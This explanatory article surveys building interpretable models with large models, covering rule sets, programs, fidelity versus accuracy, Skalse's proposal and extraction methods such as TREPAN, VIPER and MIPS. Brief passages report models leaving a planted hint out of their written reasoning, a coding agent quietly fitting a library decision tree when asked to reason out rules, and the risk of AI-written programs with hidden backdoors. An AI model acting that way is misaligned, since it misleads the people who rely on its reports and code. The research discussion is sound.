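# Using large models to build interpretable models

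## What does it mean to build an interpretable model instead of interpreting a large one?

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output, such as an email into a verdict of "spam" or "not spam", or a patient's record into an estimated risk of death. In a large neural network, the procedure is arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a person cannot tell from those numbers why one email was marked as spam and another was not. Researchers who want to know have two broad options. They can try to explain the trained network, which is called post hoc interpretation, or they can use an inherently interpretable model, which people can understand by reading the model itself, such as a list of three if-then rules.

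Inherently interpretable models are older than deep learning, and people have mostly found them by statistical fitting or specialized search. The newer idea is to have a large model, called the builder model, write them or help fit them. The resulting rule set, tree, formula or program is called the generated model. It replaces the large model at run time, when the deployed system handles a new input.

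*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case that gives one reason to want a readable model even when an unreadable one predicts well. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data, these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, but a person who could read the model might have noticed it.

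### Explaining a model and having a readable one

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin observes that an "explanation" of a model is usually a second model, fitted to reproduce most of the first one's outputs. The explanation cannot match the original model on every input, because it would then be the same function in readable form and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time, for example, is wrong the other 10%, and its user does not know on which inputs.

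Agreement on outputs is not enough either, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and history. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, but outsiders can't check because the formula is secret. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-line rule list that she says is no less accurate. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they use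 sex but not race.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes a little too far, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it skips most of the arithmetic. Some explanations of networks may meet that standard, but one cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it does.

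Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum roughly while a parallel path works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Barez and colleagues report a more troubling case, in which experimenters put an answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers warn that tests of this kind can overstate the problem. Some groups now try to fix it by training models to describe their own internal mechanisms, which is the aim of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

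Researchers can also examine the network's internals directly, but so far only in part. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) finds gaps in most post hoc methods. Some fit a simple approximation around a single input. Others detect a concept in the network's internal state without showing that the network uses it, and still others rebuild that state from simpler parts with some error. Experiments that alter an internal component and measure the effect on the output suffer less from these problems, but their findings are so fine-grained that they rarely add up to an account of the whole network.

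Gao and colleagues also offer a usable test for whether a model is intrinsically interpretable. It is if the parts people can read are used to compute the output, so that editing one changes the output. Deleting a line from Rudin's rule list changes its predictions, but deleting a sentence from Claude's explanation of carrying the 1 doesn't change how the network adds.

### The forms a generated model can take

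The examples below all use spam filtering, and they are invented and far too small for real use. A feature is a quantity that a model can use to make predictions. Suppose that software can measure a few features of each message: the number of links, the share of capital letters, whether certain words occur, and how many earlier messages the recipient has had from the sender.

A rule set is a collection of if-then conditions, sometimes with weights. If they have weights, each matching condition adds its weight to a starting value, and the total determines the prediction.

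```
IF the message contains "free" AND a link:     add 1.4
IF the sender is new AND it mentions a prize:  add 0.9
```

The total starts at −1, and the model flags a message as spam if the total ends up above zero. The first rule is therefore enough to flag a message by itself, but the second is not.

A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question.

```
Earlier messages from this sender?  yes: not spam;  no: next line
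Does the message contain a link?    yes: spam;      no: not spam
```

A generalized additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves' values. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari et al., 2022) gives the form as g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where E[y] is the expected output, β is a constant, each f is the curve for one feature, and g is a fixed function that relates the sum to the expected output, such as a probability. Because the features are combined only by addition, one can plot each curve and read it separately.

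```
score = -2 + f1(number of links) + f2(share of capitals)
spam if score > 0
```

If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear, with one coefficient per feature. It is sparse if most coefficients are zero, so only a few features affect its output.

Symbolic regression produces a model by searching for a formula that fits data. The formula can combine features in any way that algebra allows.

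```
score = links * capitals / (1 + earlier messages)
spam if score > 0.5
```

Here the effect of a link depends on the capitals and the sender's history, so no single curve describes it. The formula is short but takes more thought to understand than the additive model.

A program is the most general form, since one can write all the others as programs. It can also do things the others cannot easily do, such as search the raw text for a pattern.

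```
def spam(msg):
    return bool(re.search(r"(claim|win).{0,20}(prize|cash)", msg.lower()))
```

This one flags any message in which "claim" or "win" comes shortly before "prize" or "cash".

Language models already write usable spam filters of this sort. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote weighted rules in code from 750 labeled text messages. The rules misclassified 2.0% of held-out messages, compared with 3.7% for the best conventional rule learner tested. Spam made up 13.4% of the dataset. On YouTube comments, the generated rules did worse than an ordinary decision-tree method, with an error rate of 8.3% compared with 6.6%.

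### How much of the large model remains at run time

In the cleanest case, a large model helps to build the interpretable model but plays no part in its predictions. Singh and colleagues define their method this way, with a language model used only to help fit the interpretable one, and the rules of Kumar and colleagues likewise run as plain code. Everything that determines the output is then open to inspection, but the origin of the generated model stays opaque. Kumar and colleagues, for example, asked a coding agent, Sol, to work out rules by examining examples. In 10 of 24 runs it instead downloaded a standard machine-learning library, and in one of these it fitted a decision tree and copied the branches out as if-then statements. The submitted code looked ordinary and did exactly what it appeared to do, so its origin wouldn't matter to a user who cares only about its behavior. But anyone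 who trusted the rules because they thought a language model had reasoned its way to them would have been mistaken.

A second arrangement keeps a large model in use to measure features that are hard to compute with simple code, such as whether a message pressures its reader to act at once. A language model can score each message for "urgency" and "impersonation", and a transparent formula can then add up the scores. Gao and colleagues describe the neural-network version, the concept bottleneck, in which one part maps the input to named concepts and another maps the concepts to a prediction. A reader can check how much urgency counts toward the prediction, but still can't see how the network arrived at an urgency score of 0.8. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the score measures urgency rather than, say, exclamation marks.

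Bottlenecks also tend to lose accuracy because they discard whatever the named concepts miss. Some designers therefore add a side channel that carries unnamed information past the concepts, so the prediction no longer depends on the concepts alone. Gao and colleagues still class such hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, with some loss of fidelity in exchange for performance. That seems generous unless one knows how much the side channel contributes. Designers do try to limit its contribution by training the model to rely on the concepts as far as possible.

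The large model can also keep choosing the actions, with readable code to check them. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. The researchers had the same model write code to block such moves, and used feedback from the game to correct the code over a few rounds. The code prevented every illegal move in 145 text-based games, and with its help the model outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, treats such code as an executable boundary between a model and its surroundings. People can read the code to see which actions it permits, but not how the model chooses among them. If a language model sorts a mailbox and a line of code forbids it to delete mail from anyone in the address book, the owner can rely on that prohibition, provided the code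 is correct, but can't see how the model decides what to do with the mail otherwise.

A project can use more than one arrangement. Lou and colleagues also had the model write its entire game-playing strategy as code, so no language model was used during play. On 16 one-player games, that code earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 High.

### Accuracy, fidelity and simulatability

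Accuracy is how often a model is right. Fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the network it imitates. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, writes the two side by side. Let W be the transparent model, B the network, h the correct answer, and ℓ a penalty between 0 and 1 for a mismatch:

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(W(x), B(x))

accuracy = 1 − average of ℓ(W(x), h(x))

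Extraction, which fits a transparent model to an existing network, differs from having a language model write rules directly from labeled examples only in what the transparent model has to match. In extraction it has to match the network, so fidelity matters. When a language model writes the rules from labeled examples, there is no network to imitate, so only accuracy applies.

Suppose that 30 of 100 messages are spam. Of the 62 messages with links, 25 are spam and 37 are legitimate newsletters. The network has learned little except to flag messages with links. It flags all 25 spam messages with links and 35 of the newsletters. We can compare it with two one-line rules.

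| Model | Same output as the network | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| "Flag every message with a link" | 98 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| "Never flag anything" | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The link rule is a poor filter, but its fidelity of 98% makes it an excellent description of the network, and the engineers would see from it immediately what had gone wrong. The other rule has higher accuracy but is useless. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one class is much more common than the other.

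A simple model can closely match a good network's predictions and still be much less accurate than the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the data. This is one network on one dataset, and the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

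Bewley adopts Zhou's earlier argument that one has to choose between fidelity to the network and accuracy, because wherever the network errs, a transparent model cannot match both the network and the truth. Someone who wants to replace the network should aim for accuracy and ignore fidelity. If the goal is to understand a network that will stay in use, a copy that outperforms it is a bad result, because it hides the network's faults.

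For agents that act over many steps, the measures differ even more. In driving experiments that Bewley cites, the largest decision trees reproduced a policy's choices more than 99.9% of the time on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Each action changes the situation for the next one, so a rare disagreement can lead the car into states that were not in the copy's training data.

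Simulatability, unlike those two measures, depends on the reader. Lipton's strict version requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton points out that a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accordingly caps the depth of the trees it counts as simulatable. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, which would put even a modest rule set near the limit.

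Lipton also distinguishes a model's size from the work that one prediction takes, which can be small even for a large model. One of the models of Singh and colleagues is essentially a dictionary that assigns a number to every short phrase in the training text. Their collection of tweets contains 201,404 distinct three-word phrases, but a person can check the prediction for a single tweet by looking up a few dozen entries and adding them. Nobody can hold the whole dictionary in mind or predict what it will do with every tweet. The model still meets Lipton's weaker notion, decomposability, because each part has a meaning of its own. Decomposability also requires meaningful inputs, so a short formula over features that nobody can interpret fails it.

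## Why might a transparent program be easier to obtain than an explanation of a network?

Claude described itself as adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That method is correct, and a programmer could turn it into a few lines of code, but it isn't the method Claude used. Researchers needed specialized tracing tools to find out how Claude adds. Someone who only wants an adder they can trust would therefore do better to get the code, even though it works differently from Claude.

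Addition is an easy case because people knew how to do it long before neural networks existed. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, proposes the same approach for much harder tasks.

### Four ways to trust an output

Skalse observes that people can sometimes trust a solution without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a careless or dishonest mathematician can still produce a valid proof, and others can check each step. But to know that a recommended chess move is good, people have to trust the player's skill and motives or be good at chess themselves. Skalse compares this difference to the one in complexity theory between NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and larger classes such as EXP, where there may be no quick check.

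Much of what people want from AI, in engineering or business for example, resembles the chess move, and automation isn't much use if someone has to check every step. If people can't check the output, they can try to trust the network by examining its internals, proving things about it or having testers attack it. They can also try to trust the training process, which would take a better science of how training works. Skalse adds a fourth option, which is to have the network write a readable program that produces the output.

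```
training -> network -> output
training -> network -> readable program -> output
```

The program is an output of the network, so people still have to check it. But they check one program instead of every answer it gives, and they may be able to check the program even when they can't check its answers. Someone who is bad at chess can read a chess program, see that it chooses moves by looking several turns ahead, and have it play to find out how strong it is.

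Skalse's main example is medical advice that must never include homeopathy. Developers can train a language model not to recommend it and have testers try to make it do so, but they can only be fairly sure of the result, because nobody can try every prompt or understands what all the network's parameters do. Skalse would instead have the language model write an expert system, a program that reaches its advice through explicit rules like those a specialist might state. If the program can only recommend treatments from a fixed list, a reader can check that homeopathy isn't on the list and know that the program will never recommend it, whatever the input. In 2023 Skalse was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 could already write a decent expert system with a little direction, but he didn't report a test.

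The absence of homeopathic advice is about the easiest property to check. To judge the rest of the advice, the reader has to know medicine as well as read the code. Patients also describe symptoms in their own words, so something has to decide whether "my chest feels tight" counts as chest pain. If a language model decides, the system becomes partly opaque again.

One commenter asks how the plan could be safe if an opaque and possibly unsafe AI has to write the program. Skalse answers that in theory the AI's intentions don't matter if people can check the program, just as with the proof. In practice, he accepts that the AI must be willing to write the program without hiding backdoors that readers would miss. He expects this to be easier than making an independent agent safe, because a model can write software without having lasting goals of its own. That is plausible for a spam filter, but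 less so for a project he imagines elsewhere in the discussion, in which a fleet of language models does 1,000 subjective years of engineering over a weekend.

### The "at most as hard" argument

Skalse doesn't know whether an interpretable program could do a chief executive's job. But he argues that if none could, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation into something people understand, must also fail for any network that does the job. He reasons that a complete and understandable account of how the network runs a company would be instructions for running one, and somebody could write those instructions as a program.

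In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld gives a more careful version. Suppose that researchers have a network and want to explain it. They could instead look for any program that does the task about as well, together with an explanation of that program. Oesterheld argues that this would be just as useful and at most as hard. Call the network N, and let c(P) be the effort of producing a program P and explaining it. N already exists, so c(N) is simply the effort of explaining N. A network is also a computer program, and N performs as well as itself, so N is one of the programs that researchers may choose:

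lowest c(P) among programs as good as N ≤ c(N)

The inequality holds even if the explanations are partial. But it only means that having more options can't make the best option worse. It doesn't establish that any other program is easier to explain than N, which Oesterheld says still has to be argued. It also doesn't help researchers find the easiest program, and they could spend more effort searching for it than they would have spent explaining N.

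A new program is "just as useful" only if it can replace the network. A company that wants to know whether the network it already runs has a hidden flaw can't find out by studying a different program that does the same job.

Skalse's version also needs an explanation that one can run, which is possible for small networks on simple tasks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents programs extracted from small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on four simple algorithmic tasks. The programs are short and keep more than 90% of the networks' performance. One finds the most frequent character in a string by computing each character's share of the string, then outputting the character with the largest share. In "abbcb", the shares are 20% for a, 60% for b and 20% for c, so the program outputs b. But a programmer could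 have written this program without any network, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained on language.

Explanations in ordinary language don't always contain enough information to rebuild a program. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies* (2023) uses this to measure how interpretable a program is. One language model explains the program in words, another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and a third checks that the explanation doesn't include step-by-step coding instructions. The score depends on how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. This test starts from code, which should be easier to describe than a large network.

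Explanations of large networks are usually much less complete. Researchers may find that a neuron is active when a text is sarcastic, which could be true and useful but isn't enough to write a program that detects sarcasm. A commenter on *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, a forum post about training neurons to match labels written by a language model, similarly says that knowing what a neuron's activity correlates with is different from knowing what the neuron does. Another commenter argues that people need to interpret only the parts of a model that matter for preventing catastrophe. If they can do that, Skalse's argument about the chief executive proves less than it seems to, because researchers might discover that a network is deceiving the company's board without being able to write down how it runs the company.

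Even if a readable program exists for a task, people may not be able to find it. Similarly, mathematicians can prove that a large number has factors without knowing any of them. Skalse acknowledges that a language model might be unable to write programs for everything it can do, just as people are. He regards how far this will change as models improve as an empirical question. He is more hopeful about tasks where people can explain their reasoning, and thinks interpretable programs could do most of those. The explanation wouldn't have to be accurate. Claude says it adds numbers by carrying the 1, and a program could use that method even though Claude doesn't.

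Writing a transparent program may also depend on explaining existing networks first. One commenter on *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* thinks building interpretable systems could work much better than reverse-engineering opaque ones. But the commenter also thinks people probably have to reverse-engineer capable networks to learn quickly how to build systems that are both capable and interpretable.

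### Can readable programs handle messy tasks?

A commenter called Beren doubts that general intelligence can take a readable form, because every example so far, whether a brain or a trained network, is a large mass of optimized detail rather than an expert system. Beren suggests that the only understandable account of the inner workings may be a very general one, such as that the system approximates Bayesian inference over an enormous dataset. Skalse replies that this is probably true to some unclear extent, but that if it is true, full interpretability must fail as well. That is a good answer to someone who hopes to explain such networks completely, but it won't persuade someone who would settle for partial explanations, or who has given up on explanation and relies on testing and monitoring.

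Beren also argues that a model able to write an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would probably have to be an AGI already, especially since its training data would contain no examples of such code. Skalse agrees, and says the aim was to end up with a system that people can trust, not to avoid building AGI. That is consistent, but it means that the opaque AGI comes first, and somebody has to keep it under control while it writes the transparent one. The objection matters for plans to write general-purpose AI in plain code, such as the later constructability proposal, but not for narrow tasks such as writing a spam filter, which don't require an AGI.

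Narrow tasks are also difficult, because of edge cases. Another commenter asked Skalse to name a task that would take a person more than a day to write rules for, and on which an expert system would be stronger and more robust than a billion-parameter network trained on GPT-4's answers. The commenter expected that no such task existed, and had in mind tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. A rule that counts "great" as praise fails on "not great", so a programmer adds a rule that reverses the verdict after "not". The new rule misreads "not only great but cheap", so the programmer has to add another. A reader can work out why such a program failed, but that doesn't prevent the failure, and the interactions among hundreds of rules are hard to foresee.

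Skalse had no example to offer. He thinks the main problem with rule-based systems has been the labor of writing them, rather than poor performance. He says IBM's Watson took a large team four years, and guesses that fine-tuning GPT-2 could give similar performance in an afternoon. Language models could also greatly reduce the labor of writing rules. He would accept some loss of performance, and the program needn't be an expert system as long as it is transparent. A cheap model wrote the spam rules of Kumar and colleagues, so the prediction about labor has come true on a small scale.

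Labor was probably not the only obstacle, though. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, took about 2,000 person-years and reached some 30 million assertions without the breakthrough that its founder kept predicting. That is twice the effort of Skalse's imagined weekend. Language models may use the time better, because they start with far more knowledge. But even if they can write rules quickly, nobody could read 30 million of them, however clear each one was.

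### Mixed systems

Oesterheld expects that for many tasks a fully readable program won't be competitive, and he suggests settling for programs that are readable in part. In chess, the least readable design is a single network that looks at the board and picks a move. A more readable one divides the work. Ordinary code lists the legal moves, the possible replies and so on to a fixed depth, and a network only scores the positions at the end. The code then works backward, assuming that each side chooses its best option:

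```
at the depth limit:      value = the network's score
on the program's turn:   value = highest value among the next positions
on the opponent's turn:  value = lowest value among the next positions
```

A reader can trace the chosen move to the position that the program expects to reach, but can't see why the network gave that position a high score. Replacing the network with a sum of scores for separate features, such as whether White still has both bishops, would make the program even easier to read. Oesterheld also suggests having language models write a thousand functions that detect such features and feeding the results to a network, which could then be smaller and leave less to interpret. He leaves open how much smaller it could be. He adds that, as far as he knows, the strongest chess programs already include hand-coded search, so including it need not make a chess program weaker.

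Skalse agrees that competitive systems would probably need some opaque components, at least in some domains, and says that whether this is acceptable depends partly on how people use the system. It also depends on what the opaque component can affect. The chess network only returns a number for a position, so an error in it can at worst lose the game. But a program for running a company could search over business plans in the same way, using a network to score each plan. People could read the search code, but nearly all of the judgment, including what counts as a good outcome, would be inside the network.

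*A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* makes a similar compromise within a network. A language model would label the neurons in one layer, and developers would train each neuron to behave as its label predicts. They would then freeze that layer, train the rest of the network on its original task, and repeat this for the next layer. The author expects this to hurt performance and suggests adding some unlabeled neurons to recover it, which would at least confine the uninterpretable computation to one part of the network. The author calls the idea extremely speculative and had not tried it. One commenter warns that people will choose more powerful models unless an interpretable design scales at least as well.

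### When the only reason is that it works on average

Oesterheld doubts that anyone will ever fully interpret a chess network with a rating of 3600, far above any human player. He expects that at some points the only answer to "why?" will be that a certain feature of a position correlates with winning. A readable program of the same strength would probably rely on such features too.

Skalse doesn't think this is necessarily a problem. He considers the advice to solve a maze from the end interpretable, even without a deeper reason why it helps. All knowledge rests on statistical regularities somewhere, so anyone who keeps asking "why?" eventually runs out of answers. He thinks even a large collection of rules of thumb is arguably fine if each one is intelligible.

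This standard can miss errors like that of the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Its rule was intelligible and true on average in the hospitals' records, but dangerous to follow. In his reply to Skalse, Oesterheld thinks it also matters whether a person can understand how a rule could be useful. That comes closer to catching the error, because a doctor who tried to understand how asthma could protect people from pneumonia would soon have become suspicious. For risks from AI, Oesterheld suggests a lower bar, that people understand a program well enough to tell that it isn't doing anything problematic. This would allow an unexplained preference for some arrangement of pawns, since it can't do any harm outside the game, but should rule out an unexplained preference about which patients get intensive care.

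## How can a trained network be turned into a decision tree or a program?

Skalse's proposal has a language model write a new program, whereas extraction trains a transparent model to imitate a network that already does the task. The basic procedure doesn't require access to the network's internals. Researchers record the network's outputs on a set of inputs, fit the transparent model to these input-output pairs, and compare its outputs with the network's on new inputs. Where the outputs differ, the researchers query the network on more inputs of that kind and refit the model.

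Suppose a network flags a message if it contains a link and the sender is new. The first batch of messages includes hardly any links from known senders, so the tree fitted to it flags every link. On fresh messages, the tree and the network disagree about some links, all from known senders. The engineers then invent a few hundred messages with links, varying only the sender's history, and run the network on them. The next tree also checks whether the sender is new. Labeled data is usually scarce, but the network can label as many invented messages as the engineers need.

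### TREPAN

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used this supply of labels to fix a weakness of decision trees. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides its training examples at every branch, so it chooses the questions near the bottom using very few examples. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates more. To choose the third question on a branch, it generates inputs that fit the answers to the first two, runs the network on them, and picks the question that best separates the network's classes. It uses at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, for each choice.

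TREPAN also has a rule for where to extend the tree next. For each unfinished branch n, it computes

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. A branch that receives 20% of inputs and gets 70% of them right scores 0.06. It comes before a branch that gets everything wrong but receives only 2% of inputs, which scores 0.02. This matters because Craven and Shavlik allowed only 15 questions per tree. They did let each question take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?", which fits more into a tree but makes each question harder to read.

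| Task | Network accuracy | Tree learned from data | TREPAN tree | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, although the difference on DNA promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for the trees learned directly.

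Eshbaugh found the opposite with insurance costs, where a linear model did better when fitted to the true costs than to a network's predictions. This is probably because a linear model has few numbers to fit and already had enough data, whereas a tree runs out of examples as it branches. Extraction can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who wants an accurate model and doesn't care about the network.

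When TREPAN invents examples, it makes them consistent with the earlier answers in the tree but otherwise draws each feature separately, so it can create patients with combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient has. The tree may then use some of its few questions to match the network's answers for these unrealistic patients.

### VIPER and the problem of copying an agent

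A policy, which is a rule for choosing an agent's actions, helps determine the situations the agent will face, whereas a tree that diagnoses patients doesn't affect who comes in next. In the driving example that Bewley cites, a small error by the tree can put the car somewhere that recordings of the network never covered, such as half off the road.

An existing method called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree drive. The network then labels each state the tree reached with the action it would have taken, and researchers add these examples to the data and fit a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept this loop in their algorithm, VIPER, but gave each state s a weight:

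weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network afterward. V(s) is the total if it follows the network from state s onward. The weight is therefore the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state. It is large at the edge of a cliff and close to zero on an empty road, where the choice of action barely affects the reward.

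```
current policy = the network
repeat N times:
    run the current policy and record the states it reaches
    label each state with the network's action and add it to the data
    resample the data in proportion to weight(s)
    fit a decision tree, which becomes the current policy
return the tree that did best in validation
```

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the copy that makes fewer mistakes, and so has higher fidelity, performs worse. It can be pictured as an agent starting in the middle of a long corridor, with a large prize through a door near the left end and a very slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and takes the door. One copy always walks left, so it agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, which it passes, and it wins nothing. Another copy always walks right, which disagrees with the network almost everywhere but wins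 nearly as much as the network does.

The weights made the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, a VIPER tree of 769 nodes got the same perfect score as the network, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and the tree still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 compared with 4,189). The network played Pong from the screen image, but the tree received an easier input, the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, because a reader would learn very little from a question about a single pixel.

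Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can verify their properties. For example, they checked how far the input can change before the Pong policy picks a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, a specialized tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They also had VIPER learn a simplified Pong with known physics, in which the player faces a wall. The 31-node tree scored perfectly over 50 games, but a solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one node to handle this case and proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't fail in that case, so the extraction had introduced the fault. However,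 the researchers could check the tree for other faults, which nobody could do for the network.

A tree that software can check may still be too deep for people to work through by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out this problem with VIPER's trees, and according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), they are also larger than their performance requires. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shorten extracted trees. They try an edit, rerun the policy, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance hasn't dropped by more than a set margin.

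### Reading a program out of the network's internals

TREPAN and VIPER use only the network's outputs, so their trees can reach the same answers in a completely different way from the network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, which uses the network's internals, and applied it to small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory of earlier items.

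MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so even a tiny network's weights look arbitrary. MIPS converts them to a simpler equivalent set and rounds those that are almost whole numbers. It then looks for whole numbers in the hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS can store k instead. In other networks the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters, which MIPS converts to bits. The network can then be written as a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them in a Python loop.

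For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. The resulting program, in outline, is:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits c and d, starting from the right:
    output bit = 1 if carry + c + d is odd, otherwise 0
    carry      = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the method of carrying the 1, which Claude describes but doesn't use. The small network uses it, storing the carry as one of the two bits in its hidden state. Michaud and colleagues also proved, with some manual work, that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

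MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but missed 13 of the ones that MIPS solved. It had only ten input values with their matching outputs to work from, and three attempts. It is also several generations old now, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

MIPS found programs for the sum of the last two, three and up to seven numbers, but not for the largest number so far or the most common one. It managed addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, and the search for a formula failed even when a person could still spot the pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most common number, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't handle because it looks for bits and whole numbers. The test conditions were also favorable, because Michaud and colleagues left out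 every task that their networks hadn't learned perfectly, and no network needed more than 81 numbers in its hidden state. The same procedure is unlikely to work on a language model, which is much larger and rarely performs a task perfectly.

### Lines and formulas instead of trees

Decision trees have been the usual choice for copying agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 34 works up to 2024 that imitate an opaque policy with a readable one, and 17 of them use decision trees. Some newer work aims for something shorter than a tree.

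Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fit linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of features. Like VIPER, their method considers how harmful a mistake is. It uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse an action is than what the teacher would normally do. Fitting favors actions with a high advantage while keeping the copy's choices close to the teacher's. They tested the method on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. Plain imitation counts an equivalent action as an error, and the copies that used the advantage scored higher on average and varied less. On a task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, small errors did little harm and plain imitation was good enough.

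They also copied an agent that traded a financial asset and was built from large collections of decision trees instead of a neural network. A standard importance measure suggested that most of the agent's features mattered, but the linear copy amounted to one rule: buy if the first level of the order book has more demand than supply, and sell if it has less. This rule is profitable only if trades are free.

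Their method works from a fixed set of recordings, which is convenient when nobody can query the teacher anymore. But it can't use DAGGER's remedy of querying the teacher in states that only the copy reaches.

Searching for a formula that matches a trained network can be slow. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, trained a transformer to write one in seconds. They generated 450,100 random formulas, ran each on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover each formula from 64 inputs and the resulting actions. They then tested it on 243 networks, each with 300 weights and each controlling a simulated creature that walks around a grid eating grass. The transformer took an average of 0.63 seconds per network, or 4.08 with a wider search. Its formulas matched the networks more often on average than those from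 a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes. Training the transformer took about 28 hours but only has to be done once.

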